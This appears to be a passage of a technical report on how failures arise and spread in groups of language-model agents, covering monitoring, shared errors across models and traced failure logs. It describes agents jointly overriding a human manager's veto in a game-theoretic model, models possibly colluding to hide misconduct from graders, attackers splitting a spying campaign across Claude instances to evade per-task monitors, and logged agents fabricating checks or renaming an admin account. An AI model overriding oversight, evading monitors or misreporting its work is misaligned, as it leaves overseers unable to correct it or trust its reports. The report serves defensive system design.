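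In general, a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to reach agreement when f of them may behave arbitrarily. Four agents can tolerate one faulty member, and 100 can tolerate 33. Lamport and colleagues derived this bound for oral messages, which a faulty member can misreport when passing them on. Signatures that nobody can forge prevent this, so the other members can agree however many are faulty.

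The number f includes every faulty member, whatever the cause. Suppose each agent sends false messages on 10% of tasks. If these faults are independent, a group of 100 almost never has more than 33 faulty agents at once. If half of the faults come from a cause that affects every agent, as in the beta-factor example, the group exceeds its limit whenever that cause occurs, which is on 5% of tasks.

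| Agents | Faulty agents tolerated | Limit exceeded, all faults independent | Limit exceeded, half of faults shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 5.2% of tasks | 6.5% of tasks |
| 100 | 33 | Less than one task in ten billion | 5.0% of tasks |

Increasing the group from 4 agents to 100 therefore does little about the shared cause. The guarantee also covers only whether the agents agree, not whether they are right. When all four warehouse agents misread 05/11 as 11 May, they still follow the protocol, pass on one another's messages faithfully, and agree on the wrong date.

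### Gray failure

Huang, Guo and colleagues (2017), in *Gray Failure*, argued from experience with large cloud systems that major outages there tend to come from subtle faults rather than from machines that stop. *Paper review. Gray Failure* (2019) lists examples such as lost data packets, leaking memory and errors that don't halt the program. Huang and colleagues call the defining feature differential observability, meaning that failure detectors find no problem even though the applications that depend on the system are affected by one. The Paper Trail's *Gray Failures* (2020) gives the example of a service that responds perfectly to test messages sent from inside its own data centre, while an overwhelmed firewall has blocked its users for an hour. The problem persists, and Li and Huang (2024), in *Gray Failure*, presented further cases from Microsoft's Azure cloud.

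A better timeout doesn't help here because the heartbeat arrives on time. The heartbeat takes a different path from the work, so it can get through even when the work is failing.

An AI agent's harness can send the heartbeat without involving the model, so the signal continues even while the model repeats a failed step or reads the wrong folder. Asking the agent how it is doing adds little if it answers from its own notes. The checking agent with the old folder would reply that it had finished last night's review and found no discrepancies, which is correct according to its records.

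This failure is harder to notice than the cloud outage. Users who cannot get through a firewall know something is wrong, but a manager who relies on a checker sees the same report of no problems whether the checker is working or not. She learns that it has failed only when a bad order causes visible damage.

### Checks on the work itself

An end-to-end check tests the whole path from input to result. For example, the manager could order one tin under a made-up customer's name and see whether it arrives. The check can reveal a fault nobody anticipated, as long as the fault lies on that path. But it doesn't show which agent caused the problem, and it is too slow and expensive to run for every order.

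Another option is to use signals that the agent does not write itself. The file system's log would show that the checking agent had opened no order created since the software update. Similarly, the bank's statement would provide evidence about the payment agent, and a scale under the shelf would provide evidence about the stock agent. These signals take few resources to collect and can be monitored all the time, but they reveal little about the quality of the work, since an agent can open every new order and approve it after a careless reading. Huang took a related approach with Panorama, a detector for gray failures described in NC State University's *Harnessing System Observability for Modeling and Detecting Gray Failures*. Panorama collects evidence from the components that already depend on the suspect one and detect when its answers stop or go wrong. In the warehouse, the equivalent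 evidence would be complaints from the haulier and payment reminders from suppliers.

To test a monitor end to end, someone has to plant errors for it to find. Suppose the manager plants one false order every night, and a healthy checker catches 90% of them. A healthy checker would miss three in a row only one time in a thousand, so three straight misses are strong evidence that it has stopped working. With this test, the manager would have discovered the old folder in three days instead of three weeks.

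The false order has to enter where real orders enter. If the manager puts it in the old folder, the checker finds it every night and the test doesn't reveal the fault. She also has to withdraw the order before the payment agent pays it. A perfect score doesn't prove that the checker catches every fault, because a checker that misses 10% of faults still has about a 4% chance of catching 30 out of 30. The test also measures only how well the checker finds the kinds of faults planted, and a capable model may learn to recognise planted faults.

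### False alarms

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms if the failure it looks for is rare. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, one of which is silently broken. The company's monitor flags 99% of broken agents and 1% of healthy ones. It will almost certainly flag the broken agent, but it will also flag about ten of the 999 healthy ones, so only about one alarm in eleven is real.

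A company that automatically restarted every flagged agent would discard the working memory of ten healthy agents to repair one. Hourly checks would produce about 240 false alarms a day, and reviewers would soon stop reading them carefully.

Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% would barely change the share of alarms that are real. Reducing false alarms from 1% to 0.1% would help much more, because there would then be about one false alarm for each real one. Checking the flagged agents a second time can also help. If the second check has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent, about ten of every eleven agents that both checks flag are faulty. But the second check adds nothing if both flag an agent because the same slow network delayed its replies.

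The calculation changes when many agents fail from a common cause. If an expired password disables 500 of the 1,000 agents, the monitor flags about 495 broken agents and five healthy ones. Many alarms at once therefore deserve more trust than a single alarm, unless the monitor depends on the same password.

### The incentive to report

Agents can also notice a fault and leave it to another agent to report. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann modelled this problem in 1985 as the volunteer's dilemma. Several observers see a fault, and one report is enough to get it repaired. Each observer gains b from the repair, and anyone who reports loses c, which is smaller than b.

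Suppose each of N observers stays silent with probability q. An observer who reports ends up with b − c. One who stays silent gets b unless the other N − 1 are silent too. In equilibrium the two choices are worth the same, which happens when

q^(N − 1) = c/b.

If each of N observers stays silent with probability q, the chance that nobody reports is q^N, or (c/b)^(N/(N − 1)). At a cost-benefit ratio c/b of 0.2, each of two observers stays silent 20% of the time, so the chance that neither reports is 4%. With ten observers, each is silent about 84% of the time, and the chance that nobody reports is about 17%, which approaches 20% as the group grows. Extra observers make a report less likely because each relies more on the others.

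The model fits AI agents if they have a reason to avoid reporting, such as losing time on a task by which the operator measures them. It also requires that no agent has the job of reporting and that none can see whether a peer has already reported. The operator can change all of these conditions. Making one agent responsible for reporting removes the dilemma, and so does a shared list of open faults that any agent can add to with almost no effort.

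Copies of one model fit the theory badly because they don't choose independently. If ten copies each had an 84% chance of staying silent and always made the same choice, the chance that none would report the fault would be 84%, compared with 17% if they chose independently. But an agent that knew its peers would make the same choice would have a good reason to report, since its silence would mean silence from all of them. The theory also assumes that the agents have noticed the fault, but peers with the same blind spot may all miss it. Only experiments and incident records can show whether real agents report one another.

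### Who checks the checker

A checker that can fail silently needs its own checker, which in turn needs another. If the agents are arranged in a ring and each monitors the next, every agent is monitored. But a fault in the model they share can stop all the monitoring at once.

In practice, the operator has to end the chain with something simple enough to test thoroughly. In the warehouse, this could be a short program that calls the manager at six each morning unless the checking agent has reported the night's planted order. In case that program fails too, the manager can have it message her every day and treat a missing message as an alarm, which makes her the last monitor in the chain.

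In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a post from the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson (2026) argues that a monitor should always run on a different model from the agents it watches, ideally one from a different model family. He reasons that when a situation leads one instance of a model to misbehave, other instances in the same situation are likely to misbehave too.

Anderson also doubts that adding another AI grader during training will solve the problem. If misconduct earns a high reward, training will still favour it, and the models may learn to misbehave more subtly or collude to hide it from the grader. This argument is based on incentives rather than measurements, and it applies most directly when the grader's verdict feeds back into training, and less to a monitor that only alerts a human.

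A sound checker can also fail because it checks only part of the work. Anderson cites a hacking group, disclosed by Anthropic in November 2025, that split a spying campaign into harmless-looking tasks and gave them to separate instances of Claude. A monitor that judged each task separately had little evidence of harm, and a better checker for each agent would not have fixed this, because the harm lay in how the tasks fitted together.

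### Agents that accept correction alone but not together

Monitoring is of little use if the agents don't accept correction. Researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets humans oversee it, change it or shut it down. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) showed that a group of agents can fail to be corrigible even when each agent is corrigible on its own.

They built on a game that Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017. An agent can act, switch itself off, or wait for a human who knows the action's true value and will either approve it or block it. Waiting appeals to an agent that is unsure of this value, because the human will probably block a harmful action. It appeals less if the human makes mistakes. Suppose the agent's estimate of the value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and let β measure how error-prone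 the human is. Agrawal and colleagues proved that the agent waits exactly when

|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β).

In their main example, two agents each control one advertising campaign, and a human manager oversees both. Acting means launching the campaign despite the manager's veto. Each agent expects a value of 0.48 from its own campaign and −0.48 from the other's, with σ = 1 and β = 1. The limit is therefore 0.5. If the other agent were switched off, either agent would slightly prefer to wait, because it would expect 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from acting.

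If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and the result is 40% of the first campaign's value plus 60% of the second's. If the second agent launches, the first expects −0.10 from launching too and −0.18 from waiting, because the manager might veto its campaign and let only the other one run, so it launches. The second agent reasons the same way, and the only stable outcome in which neither agent randomises is that both override the manager.

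The paper gives a rule that explains the switch. Once the other agent is going to act, an agent should apply the waiting condition to the difference its own action makes. For the first agent, this is 0.4 times its own campaign's value minus 0.4 times the other's. The expected value falls from 0.48 to 0.384, but the variance falls further, from 1 to 0.32, and the limit falls from 0.5 to 0.16. The expected value is now above the limit, so the agent is certain enough to act without waiting.

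By the same rule, both agents overriding the manager remains a stable outcome if each expects its own campaign to be worth anything between 0.3 and 0.5 and the other to be worth the negative of that amount, so the example is less delicate than the gap between 0.48 and 0.49 suggests. But it depends on a poor manager. At β = 1, she approves a campaign worth 1 only 73% of the time. If β is halved, she approves it 88% of the time, the second agent prefers to wait, and the outcome is no longer stable. If she never erred, neither agent could do better than to wait.

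Whether agents wait as a group also depends on how the values are combined. If the values are added, agents that would each wait alone also wait together, in groups of any size. Agrawal and colleagues regard this as a fragile exception. They report the same breakdown for many other ways of combining the values, although the paper plots only the weighted sum.

In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues gave the example of two countries whose AI systems respond to a cyber crisis. In their invented payoffs, each side gets 6 if both systems wait for human approval and 3 if both act at once, but a system that waits while the other acts gets only 2. Both waiting and both acting are stable, so the outcome depends on what each system expects the other to do. Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025) had already studied two agents that can always ask for supervision in *On Corrigibility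 and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, but Agrawal and colleagues note that that paper's results cover only two simpler cases.

Real language-model agents don't calculate equilibria, and they can often talk to one another before acting, which the model rules out. Still, as in the model, testing each agent alone cannot establish that the group will accept correction. The model also suggests a remedy, since the problem arises only because the agents can bypass the manager. An operator can remove that option, whatever the agents expect of one another, by putting the veto in software that they cannot override.

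### Is disorder inevitable?

Liu (2026), in *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems*, makes a much broader claim. According to this preprint, silent failures are an inevitable result of how language-model agents work, unless something outside the agents constrains them. Liu lists 22 properties of such systems and derives from them an "Entropy Principle", by which disorder S grows exponentially with the number of interaction rounds t:

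S(t) = S₀ e^(αt).

Many of the premises are reasonable. Natural language is ambiguous, models vary their output, summaries lose information, and a model that evaluates its own work tends to approve it. But several others assume the conclusion. One is that small deviations accumulate until they cause a visible failure, another that errors recirculate because the system has no way to remove them, and a third that more complex systems degrade faster. Liu also writes that the conclusion follows if "any subset" of the 22 premises holds, but ambiguous language alone doesn't imply that a group will decay.

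This argument omits correction. Suppose that in each round, 2% of the facts a group has right become wrong, and the group corrects 8% of those it has wrong. Disorder then rises to 20% and stays there, because at that level the group corrects errors as fast as new ones appear. This can happen even if all the premises about ambiguity and lossy memory are true. Agents can get information that does not depend on their earlier mistakes by recounting the shelves, rerunning a test or asking the customer, and how often they do this depends on how the system is designed.

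The formula also conflicts with Liu's definition of disorder, S, as a weighted average of three shortfalls, in the accuracy of handovers, tasks and memory across sessions. Each shortfall lies between 0 and 1, so S cannot exceed 1, but the formula is exponential and grows without limit. At the preprint's growth rate of 0.0046 per round, S doubles about every 150 rounds, so a group that started at 0.126 would pass the maximum after about 450 rounds. Liu says failures appeared in production between 400 and 600 rounds.

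Most of the preprint's more than 40,000 trials don't measure change over time. Liu ran short tasks thousands of times, and the averages settled as the number of trials grew, which shows a stable error rate rather than increasing disorder. The data closest to a growth curve come from chains of handovers, where the consistency of the information fell from 100% after one step to 87% after two, 52% after five and 24% after ten. Each handover lost around 15% of what was left. Disorder on such a curve rises more and more slowly, whereas exponential growth speeds up. Liu also reports that agents' adherence to their rules fell from 94% to 61% over about 200 sessions. That would be evidence of drift, but two points can't show the shape of the curve.

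Other figures are inconsistent. The text gives the reference system's growth rate as 0.0046, while a chart of the same quantity shows 0.040 for an unprotected system and 0.008 even for a fully protected one. When some agents read a file while others wrote to it, the corruption rate fell from 34% with two agents to 7% with ten, although more agents should cause more disorder.

The trials also weaken the claim that decay is inevitable. When Liu added a protocol in which sender and receiver confirm each message, the measured loss in handovers fell to zero. A similar safeguard eliminated corruption when several agents used the same file at once. Liu maintains that such safeguards can only slow decay, but the preprint includes no long protected run that shows decay. Liu also designed the safeguards, and no independent group has tested them in this work.

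Liu's preprint separates rules that an agent has to remember from rules that software enforces, a distinction that is useful even without the law. If an agent's notes tell it to check for a backup before deleting anything, that instruction can disappear the next time the agent summarises them. A script that blocks the deletion of files without a verified backup keeps working whatever the agent forgets, as long as the agent cannot edit the script.

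## Measurements of shared errors in language models

The calculations in the last two sections used assumed values for how often agents fail together. Researchers have estimated the real values, mostly by putting the same questions to many models and comparing their wrong answers. Nearly all the pairs of models they compared made the same mistakes more often than chance would predict, but how much more depends on the measure.

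### Why raw agreement misleads

The simplest measure is how often two models give the same answer, but good models agree mainly because both are right. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two models that are each right 90% of the time and err independently. Both are right on 81% of questions, so they agree on at least that many. For two independent models that are each right half the time, the minimum is 25%. Raw agreement alone would therefore make the first two models look very similar, even though their errors are independent.

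*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer on questions that both get wrong. If a question has four options and each model picks at random among the three wrong ones, their answers match a third of the time.

Goel and colleagues instead count agreement on all questions and subtract what independent models of the same accuracy would reach. Their measure, CAPA, is

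(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

For two models with accuracies a₁ and a₂ on questions with m options, chance agreement is a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(m − 1). A CAPA of 0 means the models agree as often as independent ones would, and 1 means they always agree. The full version also uses the probability each model assigns to every option, so a confident choice counts more than one made by a narrow margin.

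The table applies both measures to invented pairs of models that answer 100 four-option questions. It treats every answer as fully confident.

| Two models | Both right | Both wrong | Same wrong answer | Raw agreement | Agreement when both err | CAPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% accurate, independent | 81 | 1 | 0.3 | 81% | 33% | 0 |
| 70% accurate, independent | 49 | 9 | 3 | 52% | 33% | 0 |
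| 70% accurate, often wrong on the same questions | 61 | 21 | 7 | 68% | 33% | 0.33 |
| 70% accurate, always the same wrong answer when both err | 49 | 9 | 9 | 58% | 100% | 0.13 |

How often two models agree when both err does not show whether they tend to err on the same questions. Models that do may fail together 21 times instead of 9, yet they score 33% on this measure, the same as independent models. They would make poor checkers for each other, because one tends to miss what the other missed. Models that always give the same wrong answer when both err do more harm in a vote, where two matching mistakes can outvote one right answer.

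The correlation r in the formula for the effective number of agents is another measure. It depends only on whether both models fail, whatever they answer. It would be 0.57 for the pair of models that are often wrong on the same questions and 0 for the other three pairs.

### Which models err alike

Kim and colleagues compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions from HELM, a Stanford leaderboard. When both models in a pair erred, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first set and 60% on the second. Choosing among the wrong answers at random would have produced rates of 13% and 33%.

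A regression then estimated what makes two models agree. On the Hugging Face set, agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher for models from the same developer and 7.6 points higher for models with the same basic architecture. On HELM, a shared developer added only 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered much more. Two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree an estimated 13.5 points or so more often than two average ones. An operator who replaces one leading model with another vendor's may therefore gain little independence. For example, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

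Goel and colleagues found the same trend with CAPA. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in the same band. Similarity rose with accuracy on both tests, but was only slightly higher on harder questions. They concluded that difficulty explains little of the trend.

Mistakes in the tests may explain some of this agreement. When an answer key is wrong, accurate models choose the true answer and are marked wrong for the same answer. Suppose 2% of the questions on a four-option test have a wrong key, and two models err independently. If each picks the true answer 60% of the time, they agree on 35% of the questions where both are marked wrong, which is close to chance. If each picks it 90% of the time, they agree on 68%, because questions with a wrong key now make up about two-thirds of those where both are marked wrong. CAPA rises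 only from 0.01 to 0.14 over the same increase in accuracy, so wrong keys cast more doubt on the HELM result than on the one from Goel and colleagues.

### Judges that favour similar models

Developers often have one model grade another's answers. Without an answer key, the judge relies on its own knowledge, so it passes wrong answers that match its own mistakes and fails right answers to questions it would have got wrong. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for the others, the judge overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from its own developer, and underrated stronger ones.

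Goel and colleagues had nine language models judge written answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions, and measured each judge's similarity to those models on multiple-choice versions of the same questions. The judges' scores correlated with similarity at 0.84 on average. Some of this correlation arises because more accurate models deserve higher scores and are also more similar to capable judges. With accuracy held constant, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rated Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as 71% correct and Llama-3.1-70B as 67% correct. On the multiple-choice versions, Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B had scored 51%.

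A lenient judge would also accept many wrong answers, whichever model wrote them. *Verification Mirage* (2026) separates leniency from favouritism using questions about medical images. The study used only answers known to be wrong and hid which model had written each one. It adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how readily judges accepted each model's errors. Every judge was still more likely to accept its own errors than those of other models.

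Panels of different models reduce the problem less than their size suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on language inference tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The panel was equivalent to 2.0 to 2.5 independent votes, and adding judges beyond the fifth brought almost no improvement.

### Forecasts and legal questions

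A mixed panel may improve little on a single model even in forecasting, where no model can look up the answer. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77. At that correlation, the formula for effective number makes the three models equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters (Spiro gives 1.3). Averaging their forecasts would reduce the error variance by only 15% compared with a single model.

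The questions had already been resolved, and the models might have seen some of the outcomes in training. Spiro flagged 27% of the questions as likely leaks because all three models were right and extremely confident on them. Without those questions, the correlation was 0.78.

A larger problem is that Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Any two models' errors on a question contain the same outcome, so they correlate even if the forecasts are unrelated. If half of the outcomes were yes, two forecasters who gave independent random numbers with a standard deviation of 0.2 would have errors that correlate at 0.86. The 0.77 therefore shows that averaging the three models helps little, but it is weak evidence that they share mistaken beliefs. Spiro compares it with values of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but takes those from earlier work instead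 of calculating them for the same questions. Better evidence of a shared bias is that all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

Legal questions avoid this difficulty because they have fixed answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models without internet access on 305 four-option questions. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. That average overstates the agreement if it includes questions that only one model missed, because each of those would count as 100% agreement.

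A vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions. The average model scored about 75%, and the vote beat 11 of the 15, so an operator who didn't know which model was best would have gained from voting. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting does not help because the models fail together, which is a stronger claim than their data support. Shared errors did remove most of the possible gain, since 15 models of average accuracy that failed independently would have produced a correct majority on about 98% of the questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting could not identify which one.

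Manrique and colleagues also grouped the models by how often they chose the same option, and found that the groups matched capability more closely than vendor. This measure includes agreement on correct answers, so it would group the strongest models together even if their errors were independent.

Every model missed five of the questions, and some of these shared failures came from problems with the questions. One asked about a document that the models had never received, and Manrique and colleagues classed two others as ambiguous or as a matter of contested doctrine. In the statistics, failures on such questions look the same as a shared blind spot.

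### What a second model adds

Mixing models can make a group less accurate if some of them are weak. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* tried all 455 possible trios from a set of 15 models. On the harder of two tests, the majority vote was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the best member of the trio, because weaker models outvoted it.

The result changed when the members were about equally accurate. The error correlation was 0.80 between repeated answers from the best single model and 0.42 between different models of similar accuracy. By the effective-number formula, three copies of the best model are equivalent to 1.15 independent members, and three different models to 1.63. Combining answers from three different models was on average 2.7 points more accurate than combining three answers from the best one, and it was more accurate in all 60 splits of the data.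 On mathematics, where the different models' errors were more alike, the advantage was 2.0 points and not statistically significant.

Code allows a stricter test of shared errors, because researchers can run the programs and see exactly where each one fails. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 contest-style problems in five programming languages. Voting among three programs achieved 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and voting among five achieved 44%. When one model had written all the programs, the figure was less than 30%. Five programs together solved 91% of the problems, compared with 88% for one alone. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the prompt. The researchers also read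 the faulty code and found that programs that failed on different tests often contained the same underlying mistake.

Those models wrote each program in reply to a prompt. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, tested conditions closer to agents' work by repeating the Knight–Leveson experiment with coding agents instead of students. They combined five agent products, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the original acceptance test. On a million random inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. That is nearly four times the expected number, compared with about ten times for the students' programs. The failures came from a small number of bugs that recurred across languages and agent products, and Ron and colleagues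 traced many of these bugs to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for one program to 131 for three. Of the 17,296 possible trios, 11,844 passed every test. The other 5,452 had members that shared a bug, and they failed about 416 times each on average, more than the average single program.

### Checking with another model

Unlike a voter, the warehouse's checking agent has to find faults in work that another agent has finished. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested this kind of review on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each containing five planted errors. According to the experiment's logs, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all 30 pieces. Two reviews by fresh sessions of the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one such review plus one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%.

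Two GPT-5.4 reviews did almost as well as the mixed pair, with no significant difference, so some of the gain may come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model from another vendor, found 20% of the errors per review, compared with 27% for a fresh session of the model that had written the work. The fresh session did best on code, by a score that combines errors found with false alarms, while the other vendors' models did better on tutorials.

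Song also found less overlap between reviews by different models. Of the errors detected by at least one review in a pair, both reviews detected 52% to 62% when they came from sessions of one model and 37% to 46% when they came from different models. In the run that produced the 56.7% figure, the two models still missed many of the same errors. Both missed 65 of the 150, about 11 more than expected from independent reviewers with the same detection rates. The correlation between their misses, calculated from Song's counts, was about 0.31. This is well below the 0.5 used in the earlier example of two reviewers, but it comes from one run with one pair of models.

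Several details weaken the comparison. The same-model sessions left no raw output to check. An automatic matcher scored the reviews by location, error type and keywords taken from Korean descriptions of the errors. In that run, 20 of the 30 same-model reviews were in English, so the matcher may have undercounted the errors they found. The result was still fairly stable across the runs, with mixed pairs finding 45% to 57% of the errors and same-model pairs finding 30% to 43%.

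A second model also adds its own false alarms. Song attributed 9% of the outside reviewers' false alarms to gaps in their knowledge. Most of these were claims that a feature or tool in the work did not exist. In a long-running group, an agent that accepted such a claim might remove something that worked.

### From test questions to agents at work

Most of these measurements come from single answers to fixed questions. Multiple choice can hide joint failure because at least one model will usually guess right. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* tested models on the same 79 science questions with and without answer options. The models never all failed the same question when given options, but they all failed 10 of the 79 (about 13%) without them. Agents at work rarely get a list of options, so the multiple-choice figures may understate how often a whole group fails.

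Working agents also have tools, so a checker can collect fresh evidence even if it runs on the same model as the agent it checks. *VeriHarness* (2026) describes how such a checker can compare several attempts, find where they differ, and look up or recalculate those points.

Copies of one model may also come to make different mistakes if they have different histories, because each reads its own notes and past decisions. Song's data provide a small test. The model reviewed some work in the conversation where it had written it, and other sessions of the model reviewed the same work without having seen that conversation. Their findings overlapped by 60%, which is within the range for repeated reviews under the same conditions. However, one conversation is a much smaller difference than weeks of separate memory, and memory that agents share could make their errors more alike.

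An operator can measure joint failure in its own group instead of relying on a correlation from someone else's test. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* recommends grading all the models on the same sample of tasks and counting the tasks that every model gets wrong, since no vote among their answers can get those right. An operator can test checkers in a similar way, by giving each one the same planted faults separately and counting the faults that all of them miss. A small sample gives only a rough bound. In that study, at least one model correctly answered each of 130 sampled multiple-choice science questions, but the true rate of questions that every model gets wrong could still have been as high as 3%.

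## Studies that trace a mistake from agent to agent

Researchers study how a mistake spreads from one agent to another by tracing real mistakes back through the logs of failed runs or by introducing mistakes deliberately. Testing each model separately shows whether models make the same mistakes, but not how those mistakes spread.

### A catalogue of failures

Much of the work on logs builds on MAST, a list of 14 failure types from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025). It comes with 1,642 labelled logs from seven frameworks, which are software kits for building agent groups. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a language model labelled the full collection after three people checked, on only 15 logs, how well they agreed on which types applied. They agreed closely, scoring 0.88 on a scale where 0 is chance and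 1 is perfect agreement.

The table lists the 14 types. The counts come from Wang and colleagues, who chose 95 failed runs and classified them using the list, allowing several types per run.

| Group | Failure type | Runs out of 95 |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Disobeying the task's instructions | 49 |
| | Disobeying the agent's role | 7 |
| | Repeating steps | 33 |
| | Losing the conversation history | Fewer than 5 |
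| | Not knowing when to stop | 5 |
| Between agents | Restarting the conversation | Fewer than 5 |
| | Failing to ask for clarification | 12 |
| | Straying from the task | 15 |
| | Withholding information | Fewer than 5 |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | Fewer than 5 |
| | Acting against its own reasoning | 43 |
| Checking | Stopping too early | 22 |
| | Missing or incomplete checks | 44 |
| | Incorrect checks | 44 |

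The list and the counts are both based on logs from 2025 or earlier, so the frequencies are for models several generations older than those of late 2026.

The types also describe symptoms rather than causes. Wang and colleagues traced the 44 runs with incorrect checks to five origins: 16 wrong decisions, 16 invented facts, 6 garbled handovers, 4 misread observations and 2 faulty briefs. An operator who learns only that the checker failed doesn't know whether it should have examined the source of a fact, the state of the world or the task itself.

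### Where mistakes enter and how they travel

Wang and colleagues needed complete logs of failed runs to find these origins. They took seven from the MAST logs and 88 from Who&When, a public collection of 184 failed attempts at questions that require tools such as a web browser. In 29 of these 88 runs, the group was Magentic-One, whose orchestrator directs agents that browse the web, read files and write code. In the other 59, it was CaptainAgent, whose manager assembles a team of named experts for each question.

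Wang and colleagues dropped seven logs of more than 200,000 characters, then worked through as many of the rest as their budget allowed, so the selection was not random. The sampled Who&When runs match the full collection in length, but they are short, with a median of 33 steps for Magentic-One and 9 for CaptainAgent.

A separate instance of Claude read each log and filled in a form with 38 fields, such as the step where the mistake entered and each later point that reused it. Wang and colleagues did not test whether human readers would fill in the form the same way, but they compared Claude's choice of origin with the human labels in Who&When, which mark the step whose correction would have prevented the failure. Claude chose the same step in 40 of the 88 runs, an earlier one in 37 and a later one in 11. The earlier choices don't necessarily conflict with the labels. In most of them, the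 group's plan or fact sheet already contained the wrong assumption, and an agent acted on it in the step that the humans marked.

In the median Who&When run, the mistake occurred after 18% of the steps, and the gap between the mistake and the visible failure was 67% of the run. Across all 95 runs, the most common origin was a wrong decision by an agent that had adequate information (42%). Fabrication was second (26%), where an agent stated a fact or claimed a check without any basis. For example, some agents gave a tool placeholder text instead of a real access key, and the tool reported success.

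About 20% of the CaptainAgent runs failed at the start because the manager gave its experts a garbled or substituted task, so they all answered the wrong question. This was a cascade that began with the manager, although it would look like a common-cause failure from the experts' outputs alone. Checking the task as the manager handed it over could have stopped the cascade.

Wang and colleagues counted a median of five hops between the origin of a mistake and the resulting failure, with a range of two to eight. A hop is one reuse of the wrong information, and an agent can reuse its own mistake, so five hops do not necessarily involve five agents. Usually, one agent wrote a wrong belief in its plan or notes and then repeated it in a message, and another agent acted on the message. The wrong count of tins in the warehouse spread the same way, but through an entry in a shared table.

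Because mistakes can spread by this route, it may help to check an agent's beliefs before it sends them to others. Wang and colleagues judged that tracking the source of each stored fact would have been the most direct remedy in 20 runs, more runs than for any other control. Most of those runs involved fabrications, and a rule requiring a source for every claim would have prevented the agent from storing them.

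### One run, step by step

Wang and colleagues use a run from another collection, set in a simulated software company, to illustrate how such steps connect. The agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner, through the company chat, where to find a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server.

The agent was logged in to the chat as an administrator. Instead of searching the directory for Alex, it opened the user administration page and renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague and proceeded as though it had asked Alex. Two of its later observations contained evidence of the mistake, but it used neither.

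For the remaining 81 turns, the agent reported that it was waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied and the account still renamed.

A failure detector would have found nothing wrong, because the agent responded on every turn. Waiting for a colleague is also normal, so a monitor that saw only the later turns would have had little reason to object. Resetting the agent's memory to an earlier point would have removed the false belief but left the account renamed. The colleague who received a message meant for someone else was well placed to catch the mistake, even without knowing anything about the agent's plan.

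### Evidence that no agent used

In 68 of the 95 runs, the log contained evidence of the mistake before the failure, but agents acted on it in only seven. In 41 runs, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it, and in another 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

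Another agent flagged the problem in only three of the 29 runs where one was flagged. The agent at fault or its orchestrator flagged it in 17, and a tool or dedicated checker did so in nine. The groups responded in 34 runs, usually with a retry or a new plan, but no response fully removed the wrong information. The new plan typically changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem, so the problem returned in another form.

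These figures probably make agents look more careless than they are, because the collections contain only failures. If agents caught nine mistakes in ten and rescued those runs, only the tenth run would enter a collection, and agents would appear to always ignore the evidence. This selection also helps explain why no response worked, since a successful response would usually have prevented the failure. Claude also knew that each run had failed, and a contradiction is easier to recognise when one knows there is a mistake. Without successful runs for comparison, it is unclear how often agents ignore contradictions that turn out not to matter.

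The finding still matters for the design of checkers, because in most of these failures a checker would only have needed to read what the group already had. Wang and colleagues judged that an independent reviewer could have caught the mistake in 74% of the runs. Restoring the agent's own earlier state would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the brief or the rule for stopping, so a restored agent would have repeated it. These judgements are based on logs, and nobody reran the groups with the controls in place.

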